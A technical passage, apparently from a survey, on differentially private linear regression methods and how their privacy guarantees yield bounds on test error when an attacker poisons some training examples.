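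4. releases θ̂ + N.

Ridge fits on neighbouring datasets are at most Δ apart. If both fits produce the same released vector, their noise vectors differ by at most Δ, and so do the lengths of those vectors. The noise density therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, which proves ε-differential privacy.

*Personalized Differential Privacy for Ridge Regression* (Acharya, Boenisch and colleagues, 2024) draws the length of the noise vector N from a Gamma distribution with shape d and scale Δ/ε, and its direction uniformly at random. The average squared length of N is d(d + 1)Δ²/ε². With one coefficient (d = 1), N is ordinary Laplace noise of scale Δ/ε.

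For the running data, the sensitivity bound derived for ridge is 0.052, so the Laplace scale is 0.052/ε. The noise has mean zero and does not depend on the data, so it adds its mean square to the test error. This increase is 0.005 at ε = 1 and 0.53 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.1 the test error becomes 1.29, which is worse than always predicting 0. A larger penalty λ reduces the sensitivity and therefore the noise. At ε = 0.1 the best λ is about 440, which gives a test error of 0.786.

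A loose bound on Δ reduces accuracy, because the noise variance grows with the square of Δ. The bound of 0.052 is about 2.6 times the worst case for ridge with one input variable, so the noise variance is nearly seven times what that case needs. Published formulas are looser still. The formula in Acharya and colleagues gives 0.083 here, because it uses a limit on ‖θ̂‖ twice as large, and the one in *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data* (2025) gives 0.055.

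Gaussian noise is an alternative if the owner accepts a small δ. For ε up to 1, adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation Δ√(2 log(1.25/δ))/ε to each coefficient gives (ε, δ)-privacy. At δ = 0.00001, the average squared length of the noise vector is about 23.5·dΔ²/ε². This is much larger than with Laplace noise when d = 1, but smaller when d is 23 or more.

*Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2011) analyses output perturbation for classifiers and requires a loss with a bounded slope. The Huber loss meets this condition, but squared error does not. With a threshold of c = 2, the Huber loss leaves the fit to the clean running data unchanged, and the sensitivity is at most 2Bc/λ = 0.04, whatever the responses are. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (2026) proves a bound of the same form for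 fits with clipped residuals. The added error falls to 0.0032 at ε = 1 and 0.32 at ε = 0.1.

### Why the noise has to cover every allowed dataset

Output perturbation does not work for plain OLS, whose global sensitivity is infinite even on clipped data. When all the inputs but one are 0, flipping the remaining example's response changes the slope by an amount that grows without limit as that example's input approaches 0.

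Most real datasets look nothing like that, so it is tempting to compute how far one replacement could move the fit to the data in hand and to scale the noise to this local sensitivity. But the result is not private, because the amount of noise itself depends on the data. Take two neighbouring datasets of 1,000 examples and fit them by OLS:

- The first has two examples at (1, 1) and 998 at (0.001, 1). Its slope is 1.50. No replacement moves it by more than about 1, because at least one example with input 1 always remains to hold the line in place.
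- The second has one example at (1, 1) and 999 at (0.001, 1). Its slope is 2.00, but replacing the one example at input 1 can send the slope to 1,000.

At ε = 1, the owner would add Laplace noise of scale 1 to the first slope and of scale 1,000 to the second. A released slope above 100 has probability 0.45 under the second dataset and about 10⁻⁴³ under the first, so anyone who sees such a slope can tell which dataset produced it. *On Privately Estimating a Single Parameter* (2025) therefore includes noise scaled to local sensitivity in its experiments only as a non-private ideal.

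A differentially private method can still benefit from well-behaved data if it first checks privately that the data are well behaved. Propose-test-release, which Dwork and Lei introduced in 2009, proposes a bound on the sensitivity, tests with noise whether the dataset is far from every dataset that violates the bound, and releases an answer only if the test passes. Another option is to release a noisy, deliberately pessimistic estimate of the quantity that controls the sensitivity. Two of the methods below each use one of these approaches.

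### Objective perturbation

Chaudhuri and colleagues proposed adding the noise before the optimisation. Write S for the largest change in the sum of the examples' gradients when one example is replaced, which is 4Bc for the Huber loss. For a loss that curves no more than squared error does, the procedure in this report's notation is:

1. set ε′ = ε − 2 log(1 + B²/λ);
2. draw N with density proportional to exp(−ε′‖N‖/S);
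3. release the θ that minimises Σ loss + λ‖θ‖² + Nᵀθ.

Each possible output corresponds to exactly one noise vector, so the proof can compare the densities of the noise vectors that produce the same output from two neighbouring datasets. Replacing an example also changes the curvature of the objective, and so changes how the map from noise to output scales volume. The deduction from ε in step 1 accounts for this. If the deduction would be ε or more, the algorithm adds an extra penalty and uses ε/2 in place of the reduced ε.

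The noise now does much less harm than in output perturbation. Where the loss is quadratic, the noise shifts the coefficients by −G⁻¹N/2, with G = XᵀX + λI, so a larger G makes the shift smaller. In the running data G is 1,100, but output perturbation must set its noise using only λ = 100, the part of G that is guaranteed for any data. With c = 2 and the Huber loss smoothed to have the second derivative that the theorem requires, the added error is about 0.00003 at ε = 1 and 0.004 at ε = 0.1.

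In their experiments on real datasets, Chaudhuri and colleagues found objective perturbation generally better than output perturbation, but each method is better in some settings. *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime* (Dwork, Tankala and Zhang, 2025) calculates the error of both methods almost exactly when the number of coefficients, d, is a fixed share of n. The usual guarantees aren't useful there because their unspecified constants may make them no better than the error of always answering zero. For squared error with a vanishing penalty, objective perturbation with noise of strength ν adds a²ν²/(1 − a)³ to the squared error, where a = d/n is below 1. The coefficient of ν² is 0.014 for a = 0.1, 2 for a = 0.5 and 810 for a = 0.9. Once d exceeds n, any fixed amount of noise makes the error infinite as the penalty goes to zero.

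### Noise on XᵀX and Xᵀy

Least squares uses the data only through XᵀX and Xᵀy. The owner can add noise to both to make them differentially private, then solve for the coefficients. Solving uses only the noisy versions, so it causes no further privacy loss.

In the running data, Σx² = 1,000 and Σxy = 500. Replacing one clipped example changes Σx² by at most 1 and Σxy by at most 2. Using half of ε for each sum requires Laplace noise of scale 2/ε on Σx² and 4/ε on Σxy. With λ = 100, the released slope is (500 + noise)/(1,100 + noise), and the added error is 0.00003 at ε = 1 and 0.003 at ε = 0.1.

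| Method, with λ = 100 | Added error, ε = 1 | Added error, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output perturbation, squared loss | 0.0053 | 0.53 |
| Output perturbation, Huber loss | 0.0032 | 0.32 |
| Objective perturbation, rounded Huber loss | 0.00003 | 0.0041 |
| Noise on Σx² and Σxy | 0.00003 | 0.0028 |

The methods in all four rows provide ε-privacy with δ = 0 under replacement of one example. The slope that OLS fits to 1,000 random examples of this kind has a squared error of about 0.00075 from sampling alone. At ε = 1, the last two methods add almost no error to that.

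The noise on these sums stays the same size as n grows, while the sums themselves grow with n, so the added error shrinks as 1/n² and the sampling error only as 1/n. The method works less well with small datasets or many variables. If Σx² is not much larger than its noise, the noisy version can be near zero or negative, and the estimated slope can become extremely large. With d variables, noise is added to every entry of a d × d matrix, and Brown and colleagues note that an accurate private XᵀX requires about d^(3/2) examples.

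*Revisiting differentially private linear regression* (Wang, 2018) fixes the first weakness with a method called AdaSSP, which splits ε and δ into three equal parts. It uses the first part for a noisy, deliberately low estimate of the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX, from which it sets λ, and the other two for the noisy XᵀX and Xᵀy. The penalty is small or zero when the data are well conditioned, and large enough to keep the answer stable when they are badly conditioned. On the running data at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the method sets λ = 0, the noise on each sum has standard deviation 10.9, and the added error is about 0.00015. The privacy guarantee covers adding or removing one example. Replacing an example is a removal plus an addition, so it doubles ε.

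Wang compared the methods on 36 real regression datasets, at ε = 0.1 and ε = 1. Adding noise to the two matrices without the adaptive penalty gave unstable results on small datasets. Objective perturbation required choosing a limit on the coefficients in advance, and it did not match the non-private fit even at large ε. AdaSSP and a companion method that samples from a posterior distribution did better than the existing methods on nearly all 36 datasets.

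For a line with an intercept, the owner also needs n, Σx and Σy. *Refined Differentially Private Linear Regression via Extension of a Free Lunch Result* (2026) obtains them without extra noise when x and y lie between 0 and 1. It releases Σx², Σ(x − x²) and Σ(1 − x). Each example contributes three non-negative numbers that add up to 1, so adding or removing an example changes the three sums by 1 in total, which is also the most it can change Σx² alone. Adding the first two noisy sums estimates Σx, and adding all three estimates n. The same method estimates Σy from Σxy, Σ(1 − x)y and Σ(1 − y).

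### Clipped noisy gradient descent

The most general method never forms XᵀX. It starts from some θ and repeats T times:

θ ← θ + η[(1/n) Σ (clipped residual)ᵢ · (clipped input)ᵢ + σNₜ],

where η is the step size, each residual uses the current θ, and Nₜ is a fresh vector of standard Gaussian noise. With residuals clipped at ±c and inputs at length B, replacing one example changes the average by at most 2Bc/n. The owner therefore needs no limit on the responses or the coefficients.

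Every step looks at the data again, so every step uses up privacy. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting to Noise Tails in Private Linear Regression*, give two noise levels that make the whole run (ε, δ)-private. One comes from giving each step ε/T and δ/T:

σ = (2Bc/(nε)) · T√(2 log(1.25T/δ)).

The other noise level comes from the advanced composition theorem, which bounds the total privacy loss over repeated steps more tightly when there are many of them. This noise level grows roughly as √T and is the smaller of the two from about 32 steps onwards when δ = 0.00001. Gaussian differential privacy, a variant of the definition, accounts exactly for repeated Gaussian noise and gives σ = 2Bc√T/(nε), though ε has a slightly different meaning there.

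On the running data with c = 2, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, a single step of size 1 from zero reaches the OLS slope exactly, because the average of x² is 1. The added error is 0.0004. An owner who doesn't know this in advance and takes ten steps of size 0.5 gets an added error of 0.015 with the first formula. Gradient descent avoids the matrix inversion, but the number of steps it needs grows with the dataset's condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' covariance matrix.

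The right c depends on how heavy the tails of the response noise are. Since σ is proportional to c, a high limit costs accuracy, while a low one biases the fit if the noise is skewed. Chang and colleagues show that, under Gaussian differential privacy, c should be of order

σ₀(nε/d)^(1/(2+ι)),

where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the response noise and 2 + ι is the highest power of the noise with a finite mean. With nε/d = 1,000, this is about 32σ₀ if only the variance is finite, and 5.6σ₀ if the fourth moment is finite. Heavy tails alone therefore make the privacy noise almost six times larger here. They also advise truncating residuals instead of responses. Wages and prices are positive and skewed, so a cap on the response distorts the data systematically, whereas residuals scatter around zero.

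### Privacy and corrupted responses together

A method designed to withstand poisoned responses also uses gradient descent. Standard private gradient descent clips each example's whole gradient, which is the example's residual times its input. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Near Optimal Private and Robust Linear Regression* that an attacker can evade this clipping by choosing examples with tiny inputs. If the input is 0.01 and the attacker sets the response to 100, the gradient has length about 1, so a clipping limit of 1.5 leaves it unchanged even though the residual is about 100.

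Their method clips inputs and residuals separately. It splits the data into three parts and proceeds as follows:

1. Use the first part to estimate privately how long the inputs typically are, and set the input limit high enough that it should clip no honest input.
2. Before each step, use the second part to estimate privately how large the residuals currently are, and set the residual limit so that it clips few honest ones.
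3. Take a noisy clipped gradient step on the third part.

The attacker in their theorem sees all the data and replaces the responses of a fraction η of the examples with anything at all, but leaves the inputs alone. Let σ be the standard deviation of the honest noise and α the target error, with α ≥ η and η at most a small constant (no more than 10%). Up to constants and logarithms, if n is at least

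d/α² + √κ · d log(1/δ)/(εα),

then the root-mean-square difference between the predictions of the private model and those of the true coefficients is about σα. With 1% of responses corrupted, that is around 0.01σ times logarithmic factors. Liu and colleagues also prove that no method can get below the order of ση, so the dependence on the attack is close to the best possible. If the noise has only k finite moments, with k at least 4, more data are needed: α² becomes α^(2k/(k−1)) and α becomes α^(k/(k−1)).

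The first efficient method with both privacy and robustness guarantees allows corruption only in the responses and assumes honest inputs with light tails. *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* (Anderson, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that tolerates a fraction η of examples whose inputs and responses are both arbitrary, with error α as small as about η log(1/η). It assumes that the honest inputs are Gaussian. The algorithm turns a robust estimator into a private one by choosing coefficients at random, with probabilities that depend on how many examples would have to change for the robust estimator to return them. It relies on large semidefinite programs that run in polynomial time, but the paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

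### Reweighting when leverage and residuals are small

OLS is stable on any dataset without outliers, and Brown and colleagues build a method on this fact. Their algorithm needs no limits on the inputs or responses, only a leverage limit L and a residual limit R:

1. Give each example a weight between 0 and 1, lowering the weights where leverage exceeds L.
2. Repeatedly drop the example with the largest residual above R and refit. Do this for a series of slightly increasing limits and combine the results into final weights, so that replacing one example changes the weights only a little in total.
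3. Count how much weight the filters had to remove, and test this count with noise. If it is too high, return FAIL.
4. Otherwise fit OLS with the final weights and add Gaussian noise with covariance proportional to the inverse of the weighted XᵀX.

Step 3 is a propose-test-release check. Privacy holds for every dataset, while accuracy holds only for datasets that are already clean. On those, all weights are 1 and the output is the OLS fit plus noise that raises the mean squared training error by a constant times

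LR² · (d/n) · log(1/δ)/ε².

For well-behaved data, L is about d/n, so the extra error falls as 1/n² and soon becomes negligible compared with sampling error. The noise has the same shape as the sampling error of OLS, so the result does not depend on κ or on the units of the inputs.

The algorithm returns FAIL if L is above 1/(96k), where k is about 12 log(3/δ)/ε. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, k is 160 and the limit is 0.000065. The data in the running example have leverage 0.001, so the algorithm fails on them. With the printed constants, a dataset in the same proportions would need roughly 14 million examples to bring the added error down to 0.01. These constants come from a proof and nobody has tuned them, but an owner who wants a guarantee today has to use them.

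### The privacy loss of a single example

The ε in a differentially private method bounds the worst-case privacy loss over all datasets and all examples. Wang (2017), in *Per-instance Differential Privacy*, defines the privacy loss for a particular example and a fixed dataset by applying the usual definition to a single pair of datasets, one with the example and one without it.

With output perturbation, the privacy loss for an example is the distance between the fits with and without it, divided by the noise scale. For the ridge fit to the running data set, with noise calibrated to ε = 1, removing an example that agrees with the rest, such as (1, 1), moves the slope by 0.0005, a loss of 0.01. Removing one that disagrees, such as (1, −1), moves it by 0.0013, a loss of 0.026. If the data had a second input variable that was nonzero in only one example, and that example had response 1, its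 loss would be 0.19.

The formula behind these numbers is the one that governs influence. If the noise has covariance proportional to (XᵀX)⁻¹, as in Brown and colleagues' method, the loss for one example under OLS is proportional to

|r|√h/(1 − h),

where r is its residual and h its leverage. The same expression is the distance that deleting the example moves the predictions on the training inputs. Brown and colleagues use it to argue that no private method can get away with much less noise than theirs. In the running data it is 0.016 for an agreeing example and 0.047 for a disagreeing one. If an attacker moves one example from (1, 1) to (−30, 1), it is 11 for that example, about 700 times the value for an agreeing one. An example that the noise hides poorly is therefore one that moves the model a lot.

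The shape of the noise changes which training examples have the most privacy loss. Wang points out that objective perturbation for least squares corresponds to noise with covariance proportional to (XᵀX)⁻². With this noise, an example's privacy loss depends only on its residual and the length of its input, not on its leverage.

In a simulation with a linear model, Wang found that the privacy loss of the people in the dataset was less than a tenth of the worst-case ε. He warns that such figures do not replace the worst-case guarantee, and that using them to set the noise repeats the mistake of setting it from local sensitivity. They also contain private information, so he says the data owner should not publish them or even show them to the people concerned.

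(The general lemma in the paper gives the loss as γΔ√(log(1.25/δ)) for noise covariance A⁻¹/γ. The correct factor in front is √γ, and the logarithm needs a factor of 2.)

### How many examples private regression needs

Theorists compare methods by the number of examples needed to bring the prediction error down to σα. Without privacy, d/α² is enough. With privacy, the known lower bounds add d/(αε) and log(1/δ)/ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. An algorithm from 2022 nearly reaches these bounds but takes exponential time. The efficient methods each give up something different:

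- Liu and colleagues need d/α² + √κ · d log(1/δ)/(αε), which grows with the condition number.
- Brown and colleagues need d/α² + d√(log(1/δ))/(αε) + d log²(1/δ)/ε², which is expensive at small ε.
- Anderson and colleagues need d²/α² + d/(αε) + log(1/δ)/ε, which is expensive in high dimensions. A version with δ = 0 replaces the last term with d/ε times the logarithm of known limits on the coefficients and inputs. It was the first efficient method for δ = 0.

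Here are these formulas for 100 coefficients, α = 0.1, δ = 0.000001 and κ = 100, with all constants set to 1:

| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential time | 11,000 | 21,000 |
| Brown and colleagues | 33,000 | 2.0 million |
| Liu and colleagues | 148,000 | 1.4 million |
| Anderson and colleagues | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |

The table is useful only for seeing which term dominates, because the real constants differ, as the calculation for the running data showed. Brown and colleagues' method is best at moderate ε, but it loses its advantage under strict privacy (small ε) because the term for its test grows as 1/ε².

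The 33,000 in the second row is compatible with Anderson and colleagues' argument that efficient algorithms cannot avoid the d² term. Their argument concerns very strong guarantees, with δ and the failure probability exponentially small in n. An algorithm with such guarantees automatically tolerates a constant fraction of arbitrary outliers, and there is evidence that efficient robust regression needs about d² examples when the covariance of the inputs is unknown. Brown and colleagues' requirement can never hold when δ is that small, because log²(1/δ) is then of order n².

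*On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) identifies Anderson and colleagues' algorithm as the best efficient algorithm in general and Brown and colleagues' as the best when n is below the order of d². It also uses the link between privacy and robustness to derive limits on what efficient private algorithms can do in that range. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) shows that the d² term drops to d if the owner knows that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

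### Mistakes that break the guarantee

The most common mistake is to take the clipping limits from the data. If the owner sets b to the largest response in the training set, replacing one example can make b and the noise a thousand times larger, and the size of the noise then reveals that example. Standardising variables with the sample's own mean and standard deviation is routine, but it has the same problem, which often goes unnoticed. Wang's comparison on 36 datasets starts with this step, so its accuracy figures don't include the accuracy lost by doing it privately. The limits can come from outside knowledge, such as the range of a sensor, or from a private estimate that uses part of ε, as in Liu and colleagues' method.

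Tuning λ on the data also adds to the privacy loss. If the owner fits ten values of λ, each with ε = 1, and keeps the best, simple accounting gives a total ε of up to 10. Chaudhuri and colleagues train each candidate on a separate part of the data, then pick one at random, favouring those with fewer errors on held-out examples. The guarantee covers the whole procedure, but each candidate is trained on less data. AdaSSP avoids the search by computing λ from a privately estimated eigenvalue. The privacy guarantees in published comparisons may not cover tuning. *On Privately Estimating a Single Parameter*, for example, reports that it tuned its gradient descent baseline without privacy.

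If the responses are unbounded, ridge regression has infinite sensitivity, however large λ is. The owner has to clip either the responses or the residuals, and should specify which in the privacy claim.

A subtler mistake is to scale the noise to the sensitivity of the objective, when output perturbation needs the sensitivity of the minimiser. In the running example, replacing one example changes the mean squared error by at most 0.0067 at any slope between −1.58 and 1.58, but it can move the ridge slope by up to 0.020 on some datasets. Noise scaled to 0.0067 for ε = 1 would therefore give an ε of about 3. Writing the objective as a sum instead of a mean makes its sensitivity 1,000 times larger without changing the minimiser. *DPrivBench* (2026), a test of how well language models reason about differential privacy, includes this case. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrongly accepted the method as private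 in all five attempts.

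## Turning a privacy guarantee into a bound on test error

Differential privacy limits how much replacing one example can change the probability of any outcome of training. A poisoning certificate needs a limit on test error after k replacements. A short proof connects the two, but the resulting limit depends heavily on how one applies the proof. On the running data with ε = 1 and ten replaced examples, it gives a limit on test error of 16,600 if applied carelessly and 0.757 if applied well.

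### The theorem and its proof

Write err(θ) for the test error of the coefficients θ, D for the clean data, D′ for the data after k replacements, and A(D) for the coefficients that a randomised learner A returns. Ma and colleagues proved that if A is ε-differentially private, then

E[err(A(D′))] ≤ e^(kε) · E[err(A(D))],

where the averages are over the learner's noise. The proof has three steps.

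1. *Write the average as an area.* The mean of any random quantity that is never negative equals the area under its tail probabilities, so E[err(A(D))] = ∫ P[err(A(D)) > a] da, with a running from 0 to infinity. For example, a quantity that equals 2 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise has a tail probability of 0.3 from a = 0 to a = 2, and the area is 0.6.
2. *Replace one example.* For each a, the coefficients with test error above a form a fixed set. It depends on the distribution of fresh examples but not on the training data, so the definition of privacy applies to it. One replacement therefore multiplies each tail probability by at most e^ε, and the area grows by at most the same factor.
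3. *Repeat k times.* Go from D to D′ through a chain of datasets, replacing one example at each link. Each link contributes a factor of e^ε.

For k = 10 the factor is 2.7 at ε = 0.1 and about 22,000 at ε = 1. Turned round, the theorem gives the smallest number of replacements that could multiply the expected loss by τ, which is (1/ε) log τ, rounded up:

| Loss multiplied by | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
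|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 231 | 24 | 3 |
| 100 | 461 | 47 | 5 |

The formula does not include the number of training examples, but a larger dataset helps indirectly because the owner can choose a smaller ε for the same accuracy.

The proof works for any non-negative function of the coefficients that does not depend on the training data, not only test error. Ma and colleagues state the theorem for a quantity that the attacker wants to make small, such as the squared distance between the model's prediction and a target. An attacker who changes k examples cannot bring the expected value of this quantity below e^(−kε) times its value without poisoning. Suppose the owner of the running data adds noise to Σx² and Σxy at ε = 0.1, with λ = 100, and the attacker wants a slope of 0. The expected squared distance from that target is 0.209 before any poisoning, and replacing ten examples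 cannot bring it below 0.077.

The count k must use the same definition of neighbouring datasets as ε. If that definition is adding or removing one example, as in AdaSSP, each replacement counts as two changes, so ten replacements at ε = 0.1 give a factor of e^(20 × 0.1) = e², or about 7.4.

### Choosing what to multiply

At ε = 0.1, the private learner just described has an expected test error of 0.755 on clean data. Multiplying this by 2.7 gives an upper bound of 2.05, twice the error of a model that always predicts 0. The best possible slope has a test error of 0.75, so most of the 0.755 is unavoidable, and an attacker cannot increase that part.

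The excess error, err(θ) − 0.75, is never negative either, so the theorem applies to it. With clean training data, the ridge penalty contributes 0.0021 to the excess and the noise contributes 0.0028. Multiplying their sum by 2.7 gives 0.013, so the test error after ten replacements is at most 0.763. An owner who does not know the smallest achievable error can subtract any proven lower limit on it, such as the known variance of a measuring instrument.

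At ε = 1 this still fails, because 22,000 times an excess of 0.0021 is 46. But a probability cannot exceed 1, so step 2 of the proof allows a sharper bound:

E[err(A(D′))] ≤ ∫ min(1, e^(kε) · P[err(A(D)) > a]) da.

At ε = 1 the noise is so small that the clean test error exceeds 0.7563 with probability below 1 in 22,000. The area up to 0.7563 contributes 0.7563 to the bound, and the remaining area adds only 0.0006.

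| Limit on expected test error after ten replacements | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the whole error | 2.05 | 16,600 |
| Multiply the excess error | 0.763 | 47 |
| Multiply each tail probability, capped at 1 | 0.761 | 0.757 |
| Worst attack | 0.757 | 0.754 |

The last method needs the full distribution of the clean test error. A formula gives this distribution for this learner, but other learners require simulation. The method also needs clean data or an assumption about them, so an owner who suspects that the dataset is already poisoned has to get the clean distribution from a trusted sample or from knowledge of the source.

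The figures assume that the owner clips the released slope to ±1.58, the largest size any ridge slope can have for 1,000 examples within ±1 and λ = 100. Without clipping, the expected squared error would be infinite because the noisy Σx² could fall near zero, even though the chance is below 10⁻²⁰. Clipping doesn't use the data, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

### When δ is above zero

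With (ε, δ)-privacy, each link in the chain multiplies a probability by e^ε and then adds δ. After two links the limit is e^ε(e^ε p + δ) + δ, where p is the clean probability. After k links it is

e^(kε) p + δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

This is the group privacy guarantee. For δ = 0.00001 and k = 10, the second term is 0.00016 at ε = 0.1 and 0.13 at ε = 1. At ε = 1, it exceeds 1 once 13 examples are replaced, so group privacy no longer limits the probability of any event, even one that was very unlikely on clean data.

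Ma and colleagues integrate this bound to get a limit on expected loss, but they need the loss to lie between 0 and some maximum Q. The result is

E[err(A(D′))] ≤ e^(kε) E[err(A(D))] + Qδ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

(Three lines of their proof have a minus sign in the exponent that does not belong there, but the theorem is correct.)

The limit Q is necessary because δ allows a rare event in which the test error is arbitrarily large. For example, we can add a rule to any ε-private learner so that, with probability 0.00001, it checks whether any response in the data equals exactly 0.5 and, if one does, returns a slope of one million. The new learner is (ε, 0.00001)-private. No response in the running data equals 0.5, so the rule never changes the output on clean data. Adding one poisoned example with response 0.5 raises the expected test error to about ten million.

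Squared error has no maximum, so the owner has to impose one. There are several ways to do it:

- Clip the coefficients to a ball of radius W. With inputs and responses limited to B and b, the squared error is then at most (b + BW)², or 6.7 in the running example with W = 1.58. If the ball contains the ridge fit, clipping can only bring the noisy coefficients closer to it.
- Clip each prediction to ±b. If fresh responses also lie within ±b, this never increases an error, and Q is 4b². It gives the smallest Q here, but the model is no longer linear.
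- Truncate the loss and bound the truncated version. This leaves the learner alone, but the bound then has nothing to offer about how bad the rare failures are.

With clipped predictions and δ = 0.00001, the extra term for ten replacements is 0.0007 at ε = 0.1 and 0.51 at ε = 1. The second value is large, so an owner who wants ε = 1 should use a much smaller δ or a method with δ = 0.

### The additive form

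Subtracting the clean loss from both sides of the one-example bound gives a limit on the *rise* in loss. For a loss between 0 and Q, the rise is at most (e^ε − 1) times the clean loss plus Qδ. Since the clean loss is at most Q, the rise is at most

γ = Q(e^ε − 1 + δ)

at any test point. This is uniform stability, and Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, include a proof of it. As with ridge, replacing k examples raises the expected loss by at most kγ.

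The additive form gives a weak poisoning bound. With Q = 4 and ε = 0.1, γ is 0.42, so ten replacements add 4.2, more than the largest possible loss. For δ = 0, the additive bound is never smaller than the multiplicative bound capped at Q. To see this, let r be the clean loss divided by Q. The additive bound is below Q only if k(e^ε − 1) < 1 − r. In that case kε < log(1/r), so the multiplicative bound is also below Q. Each replacement then adds (e^ε − 1) times a loss smaller than Q to the multiplicative bound, but (e^ε − 1)Q to the additive one.

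Applying the privacy definition in both directions, to an event and to its complement, roughly halves the constant. The probability of any event can then change by at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is about ε/2 for small ε. At ε = 0.1, the stability constant falls from 0.42 to 0.20. For k replacements, ε becomes kε, so ten replacements at ε = 0.1 raise the loss by at most 1.85.

The additive form is mainly useful for connecting privacy to generalisation theory, in which γ limits the expected gap between training error and test error. Boudou and colleagues expect the general constant to be loose, and their results show that it can also mislead about the effect of adding noise. Their setting is again distributed training with some poisoned machines and a server that discards outliers, but each machine now also adds noise to its gradients. When the noise is low, adding more makes training less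 stable because it interferes with the outlier rule. Adding more improves stability only once the noise is high enough to hide whether a given example was in the data.

### Bounds that hold with high probability

An owner may care less about the average loss than about the chance of a bad model, meaning one whose error exceeds some chosen limit. Let β be the probability that a private learner returns a bad model on clean data. By group privacy, the probability after k training examples are replaced is at most e^(kε)β, which Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023) present as a folklore result in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*. If the owner can accept a probability of β/q, the learner tolerates log(1/q)/ε replacements. For example, it tolerates 1/ε replacements if the owner can accept a probability of eβ.

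In the running example, a slope counts as bad if its test error exceeds 0.80, which happens when the slope is below 0.276 or above 0.724. With noise on Σx² and Σxy at ε = 0.1, a bad slope has probability 0.0042 on clean data, so its probability after ten replacements is at most 0.011. At ε = 1 the clean probability is about 3 × 10⁻²², and ten replacements can multiply it by at most about 22,000, which leaves it below 10⁻¹⁷. The bound on the probability of a bad slope stays below 1 for up to 54 replacements at ε = 0.1 and up to 49 at ε = 1. An attacker needs 98 replacements to push the noise-free slope down to 0.276. This is about twice as many because half of ε is used for the noise on Σx², a sum this attack leaves unchanged.

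Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, turned this observation into a general theorem. After log(1/β)/(2ε) replacements, the failure probability is still at most √β. To tolerate replacement of a constant fraction of the data, the learner needs a β that is exponentially small in n. Adding noise to Σx² and Σxy achieves this if the dataset grows in the same proportions and λ grows with it, because the margin between the clean slope and a bad one, measured in Σxy, then grows in proportion to n while the noise stays the same size. The learner then tolerates replacement of about 4.9% of the data at any n.

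Group privacy cannot give this result when δ is a fixed positive number, because the added δ term makes the guarantee vacuous after a number of replacements that does not grow with n. Georgiev and Hopkins therefore need δ to be exponentially small too.

A randomised algorithm that succeeds two times out of three can usually be made reliable by running it many times and combining the answers, but if the algorithm is private, the number of replaced examples it tolerates stays about the same. That number depends on the ratio of log(1/β) to the total ε, and both grow in proportion to the number of runs.

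How a method's data requirement depends on β therefore affects its robustness. Georgiev and Hopkins compare two efficient private methods for estimating a mean with only s nonzero coordinates to accuracy α. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first needs (s² + log(1/β))/(α²ε) examples and the second needs s² log(1/β)/(α²ε). Solving for β shows that, given enough examples, the first tolerates poisoning of about an α² fraction of the data, and the second only α²/s². For s = 100 and α = 0.1, these fractions are 1% and 0.0001%. When comparing private regression methods, it helps to check whether log(1/β) is added to the dimension or multiplied by it.

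### From robust estimators to private ones

Conversely, Dwork and Lei (2009) observed in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* that robust estimators are a good starting point for private ones, since neither kind should change much when one example does. But theorems about robustness usually assume that the data come from something close to a well-behaved distribution, whereas privacy has to hold for every dataset. Dwork and Lei's propose-test-release method addresses this difference by privately testing the dataset before releasing an estimate.

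They used it first to release the interquartile range, the distance between the lower and upper quartiles. The algorithm divides the possible values into bins and counts how many examples would have to change to move the answer out of its bin. It adds noise to this count and releases a noisy answer only if the noisy count is high enough. With 1,000 examples, the bins are about 14% wide and the threshold is about 49 changes. If the first test fails, the algorithm tries again with the bins shifted by half a width, because the true value may lie close to the edge of a bin.

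According to Asi and colleagues, general conversions of this kind give private estimators whose error is larger than necessary by a factor of about 1/ε. They found a better conversion, which Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2024) found independently in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*. The better conversion scores each candidate θ by the number of examples that would have to change before the robust estimator returned θ or something very close to it, then picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to e^(−ε·score/2).

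This is private because replacing one example changes every score by at most 1. That changes each candidate's weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2) and the sum of all weights by at most the same factor, for a total of e^ε. It is accurate because candidates with high scores have tiny weights, and a candidate with a low score is, by robustness, close to the truth. The only danger is that there are so many bad candidates that their weights add up. If the candidates fill a ball of radius R in d dimensions and the owner wants precision ρ, the robust estimator has to withstand

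2(d log(R/ρ + 1) + log(1/β))/ε

changed examples. For one coefficient with R = 1.58, ρ = 0.01, β = 0.01 and ε = 1, this is 20 examples. For 100 coefficients it is 1,023, more than the running dataset contains.

The factor d is the main gap between privacy and robustness. Asi and colleagues prove that, for a single number with a known range, the best error under ε-privacy is within a constant factor of the best error when an attacker changes about log(n)/ε examples. With d coefficients, their general argument leaves a gap of about a factor of d. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs, converting a robust estimator into a private one still gives the best possible ε-private error up to logarithmic factors.

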